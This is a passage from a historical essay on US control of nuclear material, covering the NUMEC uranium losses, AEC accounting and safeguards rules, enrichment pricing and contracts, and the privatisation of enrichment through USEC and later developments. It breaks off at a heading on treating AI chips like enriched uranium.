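| Minus measured waste | 1 | 0.2 |
| Minus closing stock | 28 | 1.0 |
| Material unaccounted for | 1 | 1.2 |

The closing stock has the largest error because some of it is scrap, which is hard to sample. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the error in the result is the square root of the sum of their squares, or about 1.2 kilograms.

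The missing kilogram is therefore smaller than the typical error, so the factory may have lost nothing. A kilogram may also have gone up the chimney, or an employee may have stolen it. An employee could even have stolen two kilograms if measurement error hid one of them. If ten kilograms were missing, measurement error would be an unlikely explanation, but the balance still could not show whether the uranium had gone down the drains or been stolen.

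Random errors tend to even out over many balances, but a scale that always reads slightly high produces an error that keeps growing. By the end of 1966 NUMEC had received about 21,750 kilograms of uranium-235 at Apollo and shipped 19,865. It had 1,625 in stock and reported losing the other 260, or 1.2 per cent of receipts. A constant 1 per cent error in measuring receipts would alone have produced a gap of more than 200 kilograms.

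A company can narrow down when and where a loss occurred by taking inventory often and keeping a separate balance for each part of the factory. NUMEC did neither reliably. It took no physical inventory between March 1961 and May 1962, and it later inventoried the whole plant at once.

### Five years of warnings

The AEC's New York office first checked NUMEC's accounts in September 1960 and told the company that it lacked adequate control of its nuclear material. Eight months later the same office found that NUMEC met its requirements. In 1962 a team from headquarters found incomplete ledgers and losses that NUMEC could not trace to any part of the plant. The New York office objected that headquarters was judging a private company by the standards for government plants.

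The AEC's Oak Ridge office then took over. After a one-day visit in February 1963, it called NUMEC's performance "very commendable". A year later it found mislabelled containers and, under some contracts, more uranium than NUMEC was supposed to have. The surplus was a sign that the measurements were poor. Oak Ridge warned that it might stop NUMEC from receiving nuclear material, and NUMEC's president asked for patience. The AEC began another survey that autumn, postponed the audit and then cancelled it.

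The largest shortage was discovered on a contract with the Westinghouse Astronuclear Laboratory, which was developing fuel for a nuclear rocket. NUMEC had to turn uranium into carbide particles and coat them with carbon, a process it described as "extremely dirty and dusty". It received about 1,013 kilograms of uranium-235 for the job and delivered 713 as finished product, so it owed the government 300. By the final settlement in November 1966, it had returned 233 and was still 67 kilograms short.

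In November 1965 the AEC sent a team to work out NUMEC's losses since the plant had opened. The team put the total at 178 kilograms of uranium-235 up to the end of October. It could attribute 84.2 kilograms to known causes such as waste and discharges, which left 93.8 unexplained.

### Did making NUMEC pay protect the uranium?

NUMEC paid about $929,000 for the 67 kilograms, or nearly $14 a gram. GAO thought the settlement gave the government's financial interest "reasonable protection", but the government still didn't know where the uranium was.

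The contract also let the AEC repossess leftover uranium 180 days after the work ended. Title was supposed to give the government this advantage, but the AEC could not repossess missing uranium. It extended the deadline and then gave NUMEC until November 1966 to return the material or pay.

Liability did give NUMEC a reason to search for the missing uranium. In the autumn of 1965 the company dug up two pits where it had buried contaminated waste and recovered about 7.4 kilograms of uranium-235, worth roughly $100,000 at the settlement price. The recovery is some evidence for the AEC's theory of the prudent businessman, although a more careful company would have measured the waste before burying it.

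The theory worked much less well against deliberate theft. A government that wanted a bomb might have paid far more than $14 a gram, so a dishonest company with such a customer could have treated the AEC's charge as the purchase price of uranium to resell.

In February 1966, AEC staff told the commissioners that the accounting system rested on "a presumption of honesty and financial responsibility" and might miss a deliberate, systematic diversion. The minutes are among the declassified papers that Roger Mattson collected and summarised in *The NUMEC Affair*. Mattson, a former NRC official, believes that uranium from Apollo went to Israel's nuclear weapons programme.

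### Scrap and dust, or diversion?

In a December 1965 letter to the AEC, NUMEC said the Westinghouse process itself might have lost up to 30 kilograms. It argued that the rest came from how it recovered uranium from scrap. NUMEC ran scrap from different contracts through the same equipment in one continuous stream, then divided the recovered uranium among the contracts by formula.

The formula assumed that about 1.5 per cent of the uranium would be lost. When NUMEC later processed two large batches separately, it lost 4.1 per cent of one and about 3 per cent of the other. On 1,020 kilograms of scrap, a true loss of 3.5 per cent would have been about 36 kilograms, compared with the 15 that NUMEC had declared. The company suggested that it had unknowingly made up the other 21 kilograms with Westinghouse uranium, so that the shortage appeared only when it closed the Westinghouse contract.

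GAO found good evidence of mixing. NUMEC returned more uranium than it owed Westinghouse, but less uranium-235. The original material was 93 per cent uranium-235 and the later returns averaged about 16 per cent, so NUMEC must have mixed in other uranium or substituted it for the original.

Mixing can explain why the shortage fell on one contract, but not why uranium was missing from the plant as a whole. NUMEC's two estimates of extra losses, 30 and 21 kilograms, total 51 kilograms, which nearly covers the 55 then missing from the Westinghouse contract but only about half of the 93.8 unexplained across the plant. Both estimates were convenient for NUMEC, and nobody could check them properly because supervisors had destroyed many of the production records during a clean-up at the time of a strike in early 1964. The AEC team said the records were destroyed inadvertently.

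Some evidence does support process losses as the explanation, though. Cumulative losses were about 1.2 per cent of receipts in both October 1965 and December 1966, and by the second date the AEC had been paying close attention for more than a year. A messy process would tend to lose a steady share of the material it handled. A patient thief could have produced the same pattern, but would have been taking a larger risk with the AEC watching.

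The argument for diversion starts with NUMEC's ties to Israel. Its president, Zalman Shapiro, had set up a joint company with the Israeli Atomic Energy Commission. Gilinsky and Mattson (2014), in *Did Israel steal bomb-grade uranium from the United States?*, add that NUMEC regularly sent sizeable nuclear shipments to Israel, which the AEC did not check at the time. Victor Gilinsky was an NRC commissioner in the 1970s. He and Mattson also argue that NUMEC lost a larger share of its highly enriched uranium than other firms did. The AEC's 1965 team agreed that the losses were larger than at comparable plants, but did not find the difference surprising. The team's judgment was little more than an impression, because the AEC had no standard for acceptable losses.

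In 1980 a former employee told the FBI that one night in early 1965 he had seen armed strangers loading what looked like uranium containers onto a truck. He said the shipping papers named a vessel bound for Israel. His account would be the most direct evidence of theft, but he gave it fifteen years later, after the plant's next owner had dismissed him.

The CIA reportedly found traces of highly enriched uranium near Dimona, Israel's main nuclear site, in 1968. According to Mattson, the uranium was 97.7 per cent uranium-235, a level that only the Portsmouth plant produced and that the United States used only in naval reactor fuel. NUMEC also processed naval fuel. But the CIA has not released the underlying records, and even a perfect match would show only which plant enriched the uranium, not which factory lost it. The Westinghouse material was 93 per cent uranium-235, so it could not have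 been the source without further enrichment. If the reported finding is right, it suggests a loss of naval fuel and leaves the Westinghouse shortage unexplained.

### What the official inquiries established

In 1967 GAO found no evidence of diversion, but it said NUMEC's records were too poor for it to give an opinion on what had happened to the unexplained uranium. The AEC similarly said that it had no evidence of diversion but could not rule it out.

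The claim of "no evidence" is weaker than it sounds because nobody had investigated the possibility of a crime very hard. In February 1966 Seaborg told the Joint Committee that an FBI inquiry was not warranted. The FBI interviewed Shapiro that June about whether he should have registered as a foreign agent, but did not ask him about the missing uranium. Gilinsky and Mattson write that nobody instructed the FBI to investigate the disappearance itself until Attorney General Edward Levi did so in 1976.

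In December 1978 GAO again could not say whether a diversion had taken place. FBI agents told GAO there was circumstantial information but "no substantive proof", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *GAO Report on the 1965 NUMEC Affair Declassified*. The CIA and FBI had refused to give GAO their files, which GAO's *Request for Information Relating to Report on Nuclear Diversion* (1979) called vital to a complete investigation. The Justice Department never prosecuted Shapiro.

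Officials at the NRC, which had taken over the AEC's regulatory work, disagreed about whether to say there was "no evidence" of diversion or "no conclusive evidence" (McTiernan, Nelson and colleagues, 1978, *Inquiry into Testimony of the Executive Director for Operations*). The NRC's chairman thought the second wording probably fitted Apollo better. He also concluded that regulators had to assume a diversion could have occurred and write their rules accordingly.

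The public evidence goes little further than this. A White House aide who heard the CIA's case in 1977 called it "persuasive, though not conclusive". Some of the uranium may still be in Pennsylvania. Thomas (2017) suggested in *Nuclear material doled out 'like it was candy' 50 years ago* that the only way to find out might be to dig up NUMEC's old nuclear waste dump.

### New rules for private owners

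The AEC started to change its approach before GAO reported. In April 1966 it told its survey teams to determine the probable causes of losses at private plants, as well as their size. In May it decided to rely more on definite accounting requirements and less on the value of the material.

Private ownership made this more urgent. In *AEC Regulation of Privately Owned Special Nuclear Material* (1966), Lyall Johnson, an AEC official, told nuclear specialists that the 1964 Act had ended compulsory government ownership and had also affected the agency's policies and procedures for regulating and distributing the material. The AEC had put some of its accounting rules in leases and supply contracts, and those rules would not bind a company that owned its uranium outright.

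In February 1967 the AEC moved several of these requirements into its regulations. They applied to any licensee authorised to hold more than five kilograms of uranium-235, uranium-233 and plutonium combined, regardless of who owned the material. The licensee had to keep written accounting procedures and take stock at least once a year. Factories, but not reactor operators, also had to describe their procedures to the AEC and identify the controls they considered essential.

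An outside Advisory Panel on Safeguarding Special Nuclear Material, chaired by Ralph Lumb, who ran a nuclear research centre in Buffalo, reported in March 1967. Its report appears in the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *AEC Omnibus Legislation 1969* (1969). Several other members came from industry, including a vice president of Westinghouse, so the panel had no obvious motive to exaggerate the need for regulation.

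The panel warned that accounting alone could not prevent theft, because someone could divert significant quantities within the normal errors of measurement. It also thought a black market was likely to develop, and that the uranium's high value would then attract thieves. It made thirteen recommendations, including minimum standards of physical protection for licensees, security checks on people with access to large amounts of material, and an investigation whenever a plant's unexplained losses exceeded a set limit. It did not recommend restoring government ownership.

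Licensees still had no specific rules on physical protection. AEC contractors who were not liable for losses had to keep five kilograms or more of readily weapon-usable uranium-235 under armed guard, or in locked or similarly secure storage with hourly patrols or alarms. They also had to move it with an armed escort. An AEC survey of 21 of the 39 major licensed processors found that nine already had comparable protection, and three more lacked only security checks on staff. Many companies therefore acted prudently without a rule, but the AEC could not count on all of them to do so.

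The panel also criticised the AEC for dividing responsibility for safeguards among three management groups and for sometimes putting other goals first. Two AEC divisions and the International Atomic Energy Agency had each spent an average of only about $40,000 a year on safeguards research over the previous decade. The panel wanted a single senior office to set policy and review how well the rest of the agency carried it out. The AEC had already arranged for its materials experts to help its regulators oversee licensees. By its annual report for 1969, the AEC was giving safeguards their own chapter.

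The law was slower to change. A thief who sold uranium purely for money still faced at most five years in prison and a $10,000 fine, while NUMEC's stock of nuclear material was worth $19.5 million at the end of 1966. In 1969 the AEC asked Congress to raise the maximum sentence to ten years and to let it fine licensees up to $5,000 for each violation. Such fines would have given it a penalty between a written reprimand and the loss of a licence. In a later report, *Improvements Needed in the Program for the Protection of Special Nuclear Material*, GAO was still asking the AEC to do better.

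### Ownership or oversight?

The government owned both the uranium at Apollo and the uranium in its own plants, so title cannot explain why the AEC controlled the uranium at Apollo less tightly. The difference came from the AEC's 1955 decision to rely on liability and criminal law at private plants. GAO called that decision the ultimate cause of the failure to detect and explain the losses. GAO also blamed the lack of clear standards and the AEC's habit of making suggestions to NUMEC instead of insisting on improvements.

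Ownership may even have encouraged the AEC to focus too much on financial loss and too little on the risk that missing uranium could end up in bombs. It designed its surveys of private plants mainly to protect its interest as owner, and until 1966 the survey teams did not have to find out why uranium was missing. If a company reported a loss and paid for it, the AEC's financial interest was satisfied, although a regulator worried about bombs would still have wanted to know where the uranium went.

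Title did help in one practical way, by letting the AEC require stocktaking, separate storage and access to records through its leases and contracts. GAO expected some of that control to weaken as companies became owners. But the 1967 rules showed that the AEC could impose such requirements without owning the material.

GAO thought the AEC should have stationed an inspector at Apollo. An inspector could have made sure that NUMEC took stock regularly in each part of the plant, which might have shown when and where the uranium went missing. Guards and checks on exports would have made theft harder. Even then, the AEC might not have accounted for every kilogram, since the government's own weapons plants also had large unexplained losses. All of these measures would have worked the same way if NUMEC had owned the uranium.

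## Enrichment after 1964: a government service and the attempts to privatise it

Once companies could own nuclear fuel, the government's main hold over civilian nuclear power was its three enrichment plants. As the only enricher in the country, the AEC did not need title to the fuel to decide what enrichment cost, how far ahead customers had to order and whose uranium it would accept.

### The price of enriching a kilogram

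Suppose a utility needs *P* kilograms of uranium with a uranium-235 share of *p*. Its natural uranium has a share of *f*, and the plant leaves a share of *w* in the waste. The plant neither creates nor destroys uranium-235, so the amounts of natural uranium (*F*) and waste (*W*) follow from simple bookkeeping:

F = P × (p − w) / (f − w)

W = F − P

To calculate the separative work, engineers give each kilogram a "value" that depends on how well separated its isotopes are:

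V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x / (1 − x))

The value is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and rises as either one comes to dominate. Separative work is the total value of what leaves the plant minus the value of what went in:

Separative work = P × V(p) + W × V(w) − F × V(f)

For one kilogram of reactor fuel at 3 per cent, with 0.2 per cent left in the waste, the figures are:

| | Kilograms | Uranium-235 share | Value per kilogram | Total value |
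|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enriched uranium | 1.00 | 3% | 3.27 | 3.27 |
| Waste | 4.48 | 0.2% | 6.19 | 27.72 |
| Natural uranium | 5.48 | 0.711% | 4.87 | 26.68 |

The kilogram therefore takes 3.27 + 27.72 − 26.68, or about 4.3 separative work units (SWU). At the AEC's first charge of $26 a unit, enrichment cost about $112. The natural uranium would have cost about $114 at $8 a pound, the price the AEC assumed in 1963. The total of $226, which excludes the cost of converting the uranium to hexafluoride, is far below the $375.50 that the AEC charged for the same kilogram in 1956.

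A plant can leave more or less uranium-235 in the waste. If it leaves 0.3 per cent, the same kilogram needs only 3.4 units but 6.6 kilograms of natural uranium. At these prices the utility would save about $23 on enrichment and spend about $23 more on uranium, so its total cost would barely change. An enricher that is short of capacity can therefore produce more from the same plants by leaving more uranium-235 in the waste, as long as its customers can find the extra natural uranium.

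### The contracts of 1966

Before the AEC could enrich private uranium, it had to send its terms, called "criteria", to the Joint Committee. The first set took effect in December 1966. Most customers chose a "requirements contract", under which the AEC promised to supply whatever a particular reactor needed, up to a limit. The customer did not have to buy a minimum amount, and according to GAO it only had to give 120 days' notice. In return, Montange explains, the customer agreed not to have that reactor's fuel enriched elsewhere, but it gave up little by agreeing because it had no other supplier to turn to.

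The AEC also promised to charge no more than $30 a unit, a ceiling that would rise with the cost of electricity and labour. Some contracts were to last thirty years. The ceiling gave utilities some protection against a monopoly that still kept its plants' production costs secret.

Clarence Larson, an AEC commissioner, later told the Joint Committee that the terms were so generous partly because nobody in 1966 could predict exactly how much fuel a reactor would need or when (Larson, 1973, *Uranium Enrichment Services Criteria*). The AEC also wanted to encourage nuclear power at home and help American companies sell reactors abroad. It could be flexible because its plants were running at well under half their capacity after the cuts in weapons production. It used some of the spare capacity to enrich uranium years before customers needed it, and Japanese utilities bought about $320 million of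 this stock.

The AEC at first proposed to charge customers for depreciation and interest only on the enrichment capacity in use, and to count the rest, on idle capacity, as a defence cost. John Conway, the Joint Committee's executive director, thought this charged customers too little. The two sides agreed that the AEC would charge for the share of capacity in use plus ten percentage points, with a minimum of 30 per cent, and for all of it once 75 per cent was in use. In 1970, when a third of the capacity was in use, customers would have paid depreciation and interest on about 43 per cent of the capital.

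GAO told the committee in 1967 that it saw no basis for calling the $26 charge a subsidy. In 1964, Congressman John Saylor had called the low price of enrichment one of the main subsidies left in the atomic programme. He wanted the AEC to charge what a private owner would.

GAO compared the charge with the government's own costs. The government had already built the plants for weapons, so it was better off with a customer who covered the running costs and part of the capital costs than with an idle plant. Saylor compared the charge with the price a private plant would have to charge to earn a profit and pay taxes. GAO's comparison is better for deciding whether taxpayers were losing money, but Saylor's is more useful for explaining why no competitor appeared.

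### From $26 to $32

In November 1969 President Nixon announced that he wanted to sell the enrichment plants eventually. Until then, the AEC was to run them more like a business. The AEC responded in June 1970 by proposing to charge what a private company would have to charge at a new plant. It calculated a charge of $28.70 by assuming a gaseous diffusion plant costing $880 million, with half the money borrowed at 7 per cent and half from shareholders who expected 12 per cent after tax.

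The argument was about how a government monopoly should set its prices. The AEC estimated that the increase itself would add only 0.05 mills to the cost of a kilowatt-hour, less than 1 per cent of the cost of nuclear power.

Congress had asked in 1964 for "reasonable compensation to the Government". The AEC's general counsel argued that the phrase was broad enough to include a profit, and the Justice Department agreed. GAO disagreed. It thought the 1964 committee reports showed that Congress had allowed the AEC to charge less than its full costs if necessary to help nuclear power, but had not meant it to charge more.

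GAO also showed that the price depended heavily on how the hypothetical company was financed. The charge fell to $26.10 if the company borrowed 70 per cent of its capital instead of half, and rose to $31.60 if it borrowed only 30 per cent. The AEC could therefore have justified different prices for the same work in its existing plants. GAO added that the AEC could calculate what a private plant would charge without making its customers pay that price.

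James Ramey, another commissioner, voted against the change. He thought it odd to judge the AEC by commercial standards when it could not borrow or spend its revenue like a company. He also believed the change would push the government too early towards selling the plants. He argued that the AEC could keep the charge at $26 by averaging costs over fifteen years instead of ten.

The AEC adopted its new rule in August 1970 anyway. In December Congress replaced "reasonable compensation" with "recovery of the Government's costs over a reasonable period of time". Two days later the AEC announced a new cost-based charge of $32, which was higher than the commercial price that Congress had just ruled out.

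GAO compared the make-up of the two cost-based charges:

| Dollars per unit | $26 charge | $32 charge |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 10.91 | 13.70 |
| Other operating costs | 2.50 | 3.50 |
| Depreciation | 3.65 | 3.30 |
| Interest, administration and research | 3.79 | 3.75 |
| Improvements to the plants | 0.50 | 1.85 |
| Interest on uranium enriched in advance | 1.15 | 1.75 |
| Allowance for contingencies | 3.50 | 4.15 |

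Electricity accounted for nearly half the increase. In 1967 the AEC had also overestimated how efficiently the plants would run at low power and mistakenly left out about $10 million a year for equipment and small building projects. In the 1970 financial year each unit cost about $31.60 to produce, so the AEC was selling well below its current cost and relying on busier years to make up the difference.

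GAO accepted the $32 charge as consistent with the new law. It also let the $28.70 charge take effect in February 1971 as a stopgap, because the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) could have justified that figure on cost alone. The AEC's general counsel maintained in *Legal Validity of the Charge of $28.70 per Kilogram Unit* that the commercial rule had been lawful when the AEC adopted it. At GAO's suggestion, the AEC agreed to publish yearly accounts for the enrichment business. This helped customers, who until then had bought from a monopoly without seeing its costs.

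### Eight years' notice

By 1973 the AEC was worried about having too little enrichment capacity. It forecast that American nuclear generating capacity would grow from 14,700 megawatts to 1,200,000 by the end of the century. Larson told the Joint Committee that the country might need eleven new enrichment plants, each costing up to $1.5 billion. The AEC was spending about $900 million to expand its existing plants, but it intended to leave the building of new ones to private industry.

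The AEC rewrote its contracts accordingly. A new customer had to order at least eight years before its first delivery, commit to fixed quantities and dates, and make a down payment. A customer that cancelled would have to cover much of the enricher's investment. The AEC also dropped the price ceiling, arguing that customers could now see its costs and that it could not predict the cost of new plants.

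Larson's main argument was that a private company could borrow money for a plant only if it had contracts like these. The AEC was using its monopoly to accustom utilities to the terms its future competitors would need. Members of the Joint Committee objected that the proposed criteria let the AEC change the contracts later without consulting them, and the committee made the AEC write the main contract type into the rules.

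In September 1973 the AEC told utilities that needed a first load of fuel before July 1978 to sign contracts by the end of the year. Those that needed one by June 1982 had until the middle of 1974. The AEC would not sign contracts for later reactors. By the end of June 1974 it had requests to supply reactors totalling 257,000 megawatts, on top of the 107,000 megawatts it had already agreed to supply, and it then stopped taking orders.

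The utilities had good reason to rush, because a reactor was useless without fuel and fuel cost little compared with a reactor. A cautious company would therefore order enough for every station it might build. The orders reflected fear of a shortage and were a poor guide to how much fuel the utilities would use. Even the AEC's chairman, Dixy Lee Ray, said the utilities seemed to have requested fuel for more reactors than industry could finish on time.

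Most of the expected growth never came. Utilities ordered only two reactors in 1978 and none in the years that followed, and the government's demand forecasts were about ten times too high. In 1975 the Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA), which had taken over the AEC's plants that January, let customers reduce their commitments without penalty. But it said it would do this only once and would not let them raise their commitments again, so many kept more than they needed.

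Montange, who had advised clients in the uranium industry on enrichment law, calls the fixed contracts a "debilitating blunder" and argues that closing the order book forced foreign governments to build their own plants. The second claim probably goes too far. Several countries were already working hard on enrichment in March 1973, according to Larson's testimony, and the AEC had noticed this by 1971, when it still expected to supply 85 per cent of foreign demand in 1980. The 1974 decision more likely sped up the foreign projects and made it easier for governments to justify their cost. A country that had bought an American reactor on the understanding that America would supply the fuel now had a good reason to want another supplier.

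### A private plant with a government guarantee

In June 1975 President Ford proposed the Nuclear Fuel Assurance Act, which would let ERDA support companies that built enrichment plants. Robert Seamans, ERDA's administrator, argued for it in a statement in the White House's *Uranium Enrichment Hearings* (1975). He said the country needed new capacity by 1983 or 1984, and that a plant took seven or eight years to build. If the government built every plant needed by 2000, it would have to spend $30 billion to $50 billion before customers paid the money back.

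ERDA had four private proposals. Uranium Enrichment Associates, a partnership of the engineering firm Bechtel, the tyre company Goodyear and the Williams Companies, wanted to build a diffusion plant. It would produce 9 million units a year, about half the combined capacity of the three government plants in 1970. Three other groups proposed smaller plants using gas centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders that separate the isotopes with about a tenth as much electricity as diffusion. Nobody had yet shown that centrifuges could compete on a commercial scale.

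The obvious difficulty was price. In 1970 the AEC had thought a new private plant could enrich uranium for only about 10 per cent more than its own $26 charge. By 1975 the companies expected to charge nearly twice as much as the government. The table uses figures from GAO and its earlier reports, and assumes 0.2 per cent in the waste throughout:

| Charge | Per unit | To enrich one kilogram to 3 per cent |
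|---|---|---|
| AEC, set in 1967 | $26.00 | $112 |
| AEC, from February 1971 | $28.70 | $124 |
| AEC, announced in December 1970 to follow it | $32.00 | $138 |
| ERDA, fixed contracts, before August 1975 | $42.10 | $181 |
| ERDA, fixed contracts, from August 1975 | $53.35 | $230 |
| ERDA's proposed "fair value" charge, 1975 | about $76 | $327 |
| Private plants, expected initial charge | about $100 | $431 |

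ERDA asked Congress to let it raise its charge to about $76 so that private plants would look less expensive. One potential enricher told GAO that this was roughly enough, and two others said it was too low. The proposal would have made utilities pay more for enrichment in existing plants to help companies that had not yet built any. It had some merit, since cheap government enrichment did discourage competitors. But ERDA's plants were already fully booked, so a utility with a new reactor could not get the $53 price. GAO noted that ERDA's charge would matter much more if the government built more capacity.

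In 1977 the Senate voted to keep a new charging system in an ERDA bill. The League of Conservation Voters supported the change in *Nuclear Power* (1977) because it considered the existing price artificially low. But Congress kept cost recovery, and the 1970 wording was still in force in 1986.

Private investors also wanted protection against failure. Uranium Enrichment Associates explained why in testimony filed with the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *Elements of a Compromise on Uranium Enrichment*. Utilities would sign long contracts to pay for enrichment whether or not they used it, and banks would lend against those contracts, but neither wanted a "dead horse", a finished plant that did not work. Because the technology was secret, bankers could not check it in the usual way. The partnership wanted the government to guarantee the process until a year after the plant began commercial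 operation.

Ford's bill authorised up to $8 billion for ERDA to guarantee the technology, buy or sell enrichment while a plant was starting up, and take over a failed project along with its domestic debts. Seamans thought the government would probably never have to spend the money, and the partnership said it wanted no subsidy. But a promise to take over debts is valuable even if nobody uses it, because it makes banks more willing to lend. However, the government had designed the process and kept it secret, so it was reasonable to ask it to guarantee that the process worked.

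GAO thought the partnership's proposal put too much of the risk on the government. Jim Cannon, a White House adviser, summarised GAO's alternative in a November 1975 memorandum to Ford. The government would expand one of its own plants, a new government corporation would run all of them, and private companies would enter the industry later with centrifuges.

The House of Representatives was almost evenly split over the private contracts. On 30 July 1976 it voted 170 to 168 to remove them from the bill, according to Voteview's *94th Congress > House > Vote 1048* (1976). The same amendment failed in a second vote, 192 to 193, according to the League of Conservation Voters. The House then passed the bill by 222 to 168, but it never became law.

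A diffusion plant started in 1976 would have opened during a glut. Either the utilities would have had to pay for enrichment they didn't need, or the government would have had to honour its guarantees. This weakens the case for blaming Congress for missing the chance to create a private industry.

The government lost money on new enrichment capacity anyway. Congress authorised more capacity at Portsmouth in 1976, and President Carter chose centrifuges for it in 1977. The Department of Energy, which took over from ERDA that year, cancelled the project in 1985 after spending about $2.7 billion. The department also expected to pay the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, about $1.2 billion for electricity that the department had ordered but no longer needed.

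### Whose uranium could the plants enrich?

The government also used its plants to protect American uranium mines. In 1964 the AEC offered not to enrich foreign uranium for American reactors until July 1975, when it expected demand to be high enough to support the American mines. Dean McGee, who ran the mining company Kerr-McGee, wanted the rule in law because miners could not plan years of exploration around the policy of the current commissioners. Congress put the restriction in that year's Act, to apply "to the extent necessary to assure the maintenance of a viable domestic uranium industry".

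A tariff or quota would have been simpler but might have broken international trade rules. Montange suggests that this is why Congress preferred to restrict a government service, although the State Department warned that the restriction might break the rules too.

The AEC's 1966 criteria barred all foreign uranium for use in American reactors. In 1974, expecting demand to soar, the AEC decided to phase out the ban between 1978 and 1983. Demand fell short, and from 1981 the miners asked the Department of Energy to restore the ban. The department first replied that the industry was still viable. In September 1985 it admitted that the industry had not been viable in 1984, but still refused to act.

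Its reason was that the restriction would no longer work, because if it turned away foreign uranium, American utilities could have the uranium enriched in Europe and import the product. McGee had pointed out this loophole in 1964, and the AEC had assured Congress that it could prevent this by putting conditions on import licences. By 1985 the government's lawyers were saying that the NRC, which now issued the licences, had no power to use them to protect the mining industry.

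Several mining companies sued and won in the lower courts. The parties disagreed about what the phrase "to the extent necessary" meant. The companies argued that the department had to restrict foreign uranium whenever the domestic industry was not viable. The Justice Department's *Reply Brief for the Petitioners* objected that this reading turned a measure with a stated purpose into a "blanket command". It argued that a restriction could not be "necessary" to make the industry viable if no restriction could do so.

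The U.S. Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the government in *Huffman v. Western Nuclear, Inc.* (1988), holding that the department did not have to impose restrictions that would fail to achieve their purpose. The ruling effectively ended the miners' protection.

The result is hard on the miners, since Congress had written the rule for exactly their situation, but it makes economic sense. The government could decide whose uranium Americans used only while it was the only enricher. By the 1980s, a restriction would mostly have sent its customers to enrichers abroad.

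### What the monopoly achieved

The monopoly gave the early nuclear industry cheap and reliable fuel. Utilities paid less than a new private plant would have charged and could change their orders at short notice. By early 1973 the AEC had contracts covering 86,000 megawatts of reactors, and some of those contracts ran as far as 2002. Foreign countries had about 30,000 megawatts of reactors based on American technology in operation, under construction or on order. Cheap enrichment must have helped those sales, though it was not the only reason for them.

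The enrichment service also gave the United States some power over other countries' nuclear programmes. Foreign customers had to accept American conditions on how they used and guarded the fuel. In 1975 Seamans argued for expansion on the grounds that the United States had to supply a large part of the market to influence safeguards abroad.

That influence depended on customers having no other supplier. By 1985 the Soviet Union, Eurodif (a group led by France) and Urenco (owned by Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands) were competing for customers. GAO's *Evaluation of Selected Features of U.S. Nuclear Non-Proliferation Law and Policy* concluded that no country could now dictate to others by controlling fuel services. The United States had probably weakened its position by closing its order book in 1974. A supplier can threaten to withhold fuel from countries that break their promises,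 but countries it turns away when they have done nothing wrong will look elsewhere.

The monopoly almost certainly kept out private investment. A private company would have had to compete with plants that the government had already paid for, using technology that the government kept secret. But it is less clear that the country lost much as a result in the 1970s. In 1985 the non-communist world could produce 41.5 million units a year and needed about 22 million. Private investors would probably have relied on the same optimistic forecasts as the AEC, and some had planned to.

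The stronger objection is that politicians and officials had to make decisions that a business would have made for itself. Congress decided how to calculate prices and whose uranium to favour, and successive presidents changed the plans for new plants. For example, the cost-recovery rule of 1970 protected utilities from a monopolist seeking a profit, but it became a handicap once there were competitors. By October 1985 the department was charging $125 a unit, while the Congressional Budget Office put Urenco's costs at about $90. The department wanted to write off about $4 billion of its investment and cut its prices, as a private company might have done, but GAO said this was illegal.

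The department was already losing customers. Its marketing director said it had lost twenty contracts, worth more than $5 billion, since 1979. It introduced a more flexible contract in 1984, but a federal court voided it because it did not meet the 1973 criteria. The ruling put about $20 billion of business in doubt.

### The United States Enrichment Corporation

Congress eventually took up the idea of a separate corporation. The Los Angeles Times (1989) reported that a Senate bill of July 1989 had the support of the nuclear industry, which expected it to keep fuel cheap, and that environmental groups called it a bailout. In 1992 Congress created the United States Enrichment Corporation (USEC), which the government at first owned entirely. USEC took over the business in July 1993 and leased the Paducah and Portsmouth plants from the Department of Energy. Oak Ridge had stopped enriching uranium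 in 1985.

On 28 July 1998 the government sold USEC to private investors through a public share offering. The Treasury received about $1.9 billion, including money that USEC borrowed as part of the sale. The investors bought a business with contracts and stocks of uranium. The government kept the enrichment plants, which Nixon had proposed selling nearly thirty years earlier, and rented them to USEC.

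USEC was in a weak position from the start. Its diffusion plants used far more electricity than Urenco's centrifuges. It was also the government's agent in a 1993 agreement to buy uranium that Russia took from dismantled warheads and diluted to reactor fuel. The agreement eliminated 500 tonnes of weapons uranium over twenty years, an excellent result for international security, but the enrichment USEC bought from Russia reduced the amount it needed to produce itself. As a private company, USEC had to answer to its shareholders for the lost business, which a government department could have treated as a cost of disarmament.

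USEC stopped enriching uranium at Portsmouth in 2001. It tried to limit foreign competition by asking for anti-dumping duties on enriched uranium from Eurodif. The Supreme Court ruled in 2009 that the trade laws could apply to such imports, according to Courthouse News. USEC was then running the only enrichment plant in the country. It also planned a new centrifuge plant in Ohio but never raised enough money to build it at commercial scale. USEC ended enrichment at Paducah in 2013, filed for bankruptcy in March 2014 and emerged that September as Centrus Energy.

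By then Urenco, which was two-thirds owned by the British and Dutch governments, had opened a centrifuge plant in New Mexico. After Paducah closed, the Urenco plant was the only commercial enrichment plant in the United States. The NRC licensed it as it would have licensed an American-owned one. Private American ownership had failed to keep the industry going, but foreign investors were willing to build under American regulation once they had a cheaper technology.

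USEC had old plants, a diplomatic duty and a competitor with better machines, so the sale does not prove that enrichment is unsuited to private ownership. The government would have faced the same competitor. But the sale made it harder for the government to keep capacity open for reasons other than profit. If it wanted an American-owned enricher after 1998, it had to pay a company to provide one.

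### The Russian ban and the contracts of 2026

American utilities kept buying Russian enrichment after the warhead agreement ended in 2013, and Russia was meeting roughly a quarter of their needs when it invaded Ukraine in 2022. In May 2024 Congress banned imports of Russian low-enriched uranium from that August until the end of 2040. Because utilities could not replace so much fuel at once, Congress allowed the Department of Energy to grant waivers until the end of 2027. Russia responded in November 2024 by restricting its uranium exports to the United States.

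The ban also released about $2.7 billion that Congress had set aside for domestic fuel production. In January 2026 the Department of Energy awarded three companies $900 million each over ten years. American Centrifuge Operating (a subsidiary of Centrus) and General Matter (a new American company) are to enrich uranium to between 5 and 20 per cent for new types of reactor. Orano, which is mostly owned by the French state, is to produce ordinary reactor fuel.

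These awards resemble the Nuclear Fuel Assurance Act more than the old monopoly. Private companies are to own and run the plants, with enough government money and demand to make them worth building. In 1975 Ford's officials hoped to get private plants built by offering a guarantee that might never have to be paid out. The department instead committed public money at the outset in 2026, to rebuild an industry in which the United States had once been the only supplier outside the communist world.

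## Proposals to treat AI chips like enriched uranium

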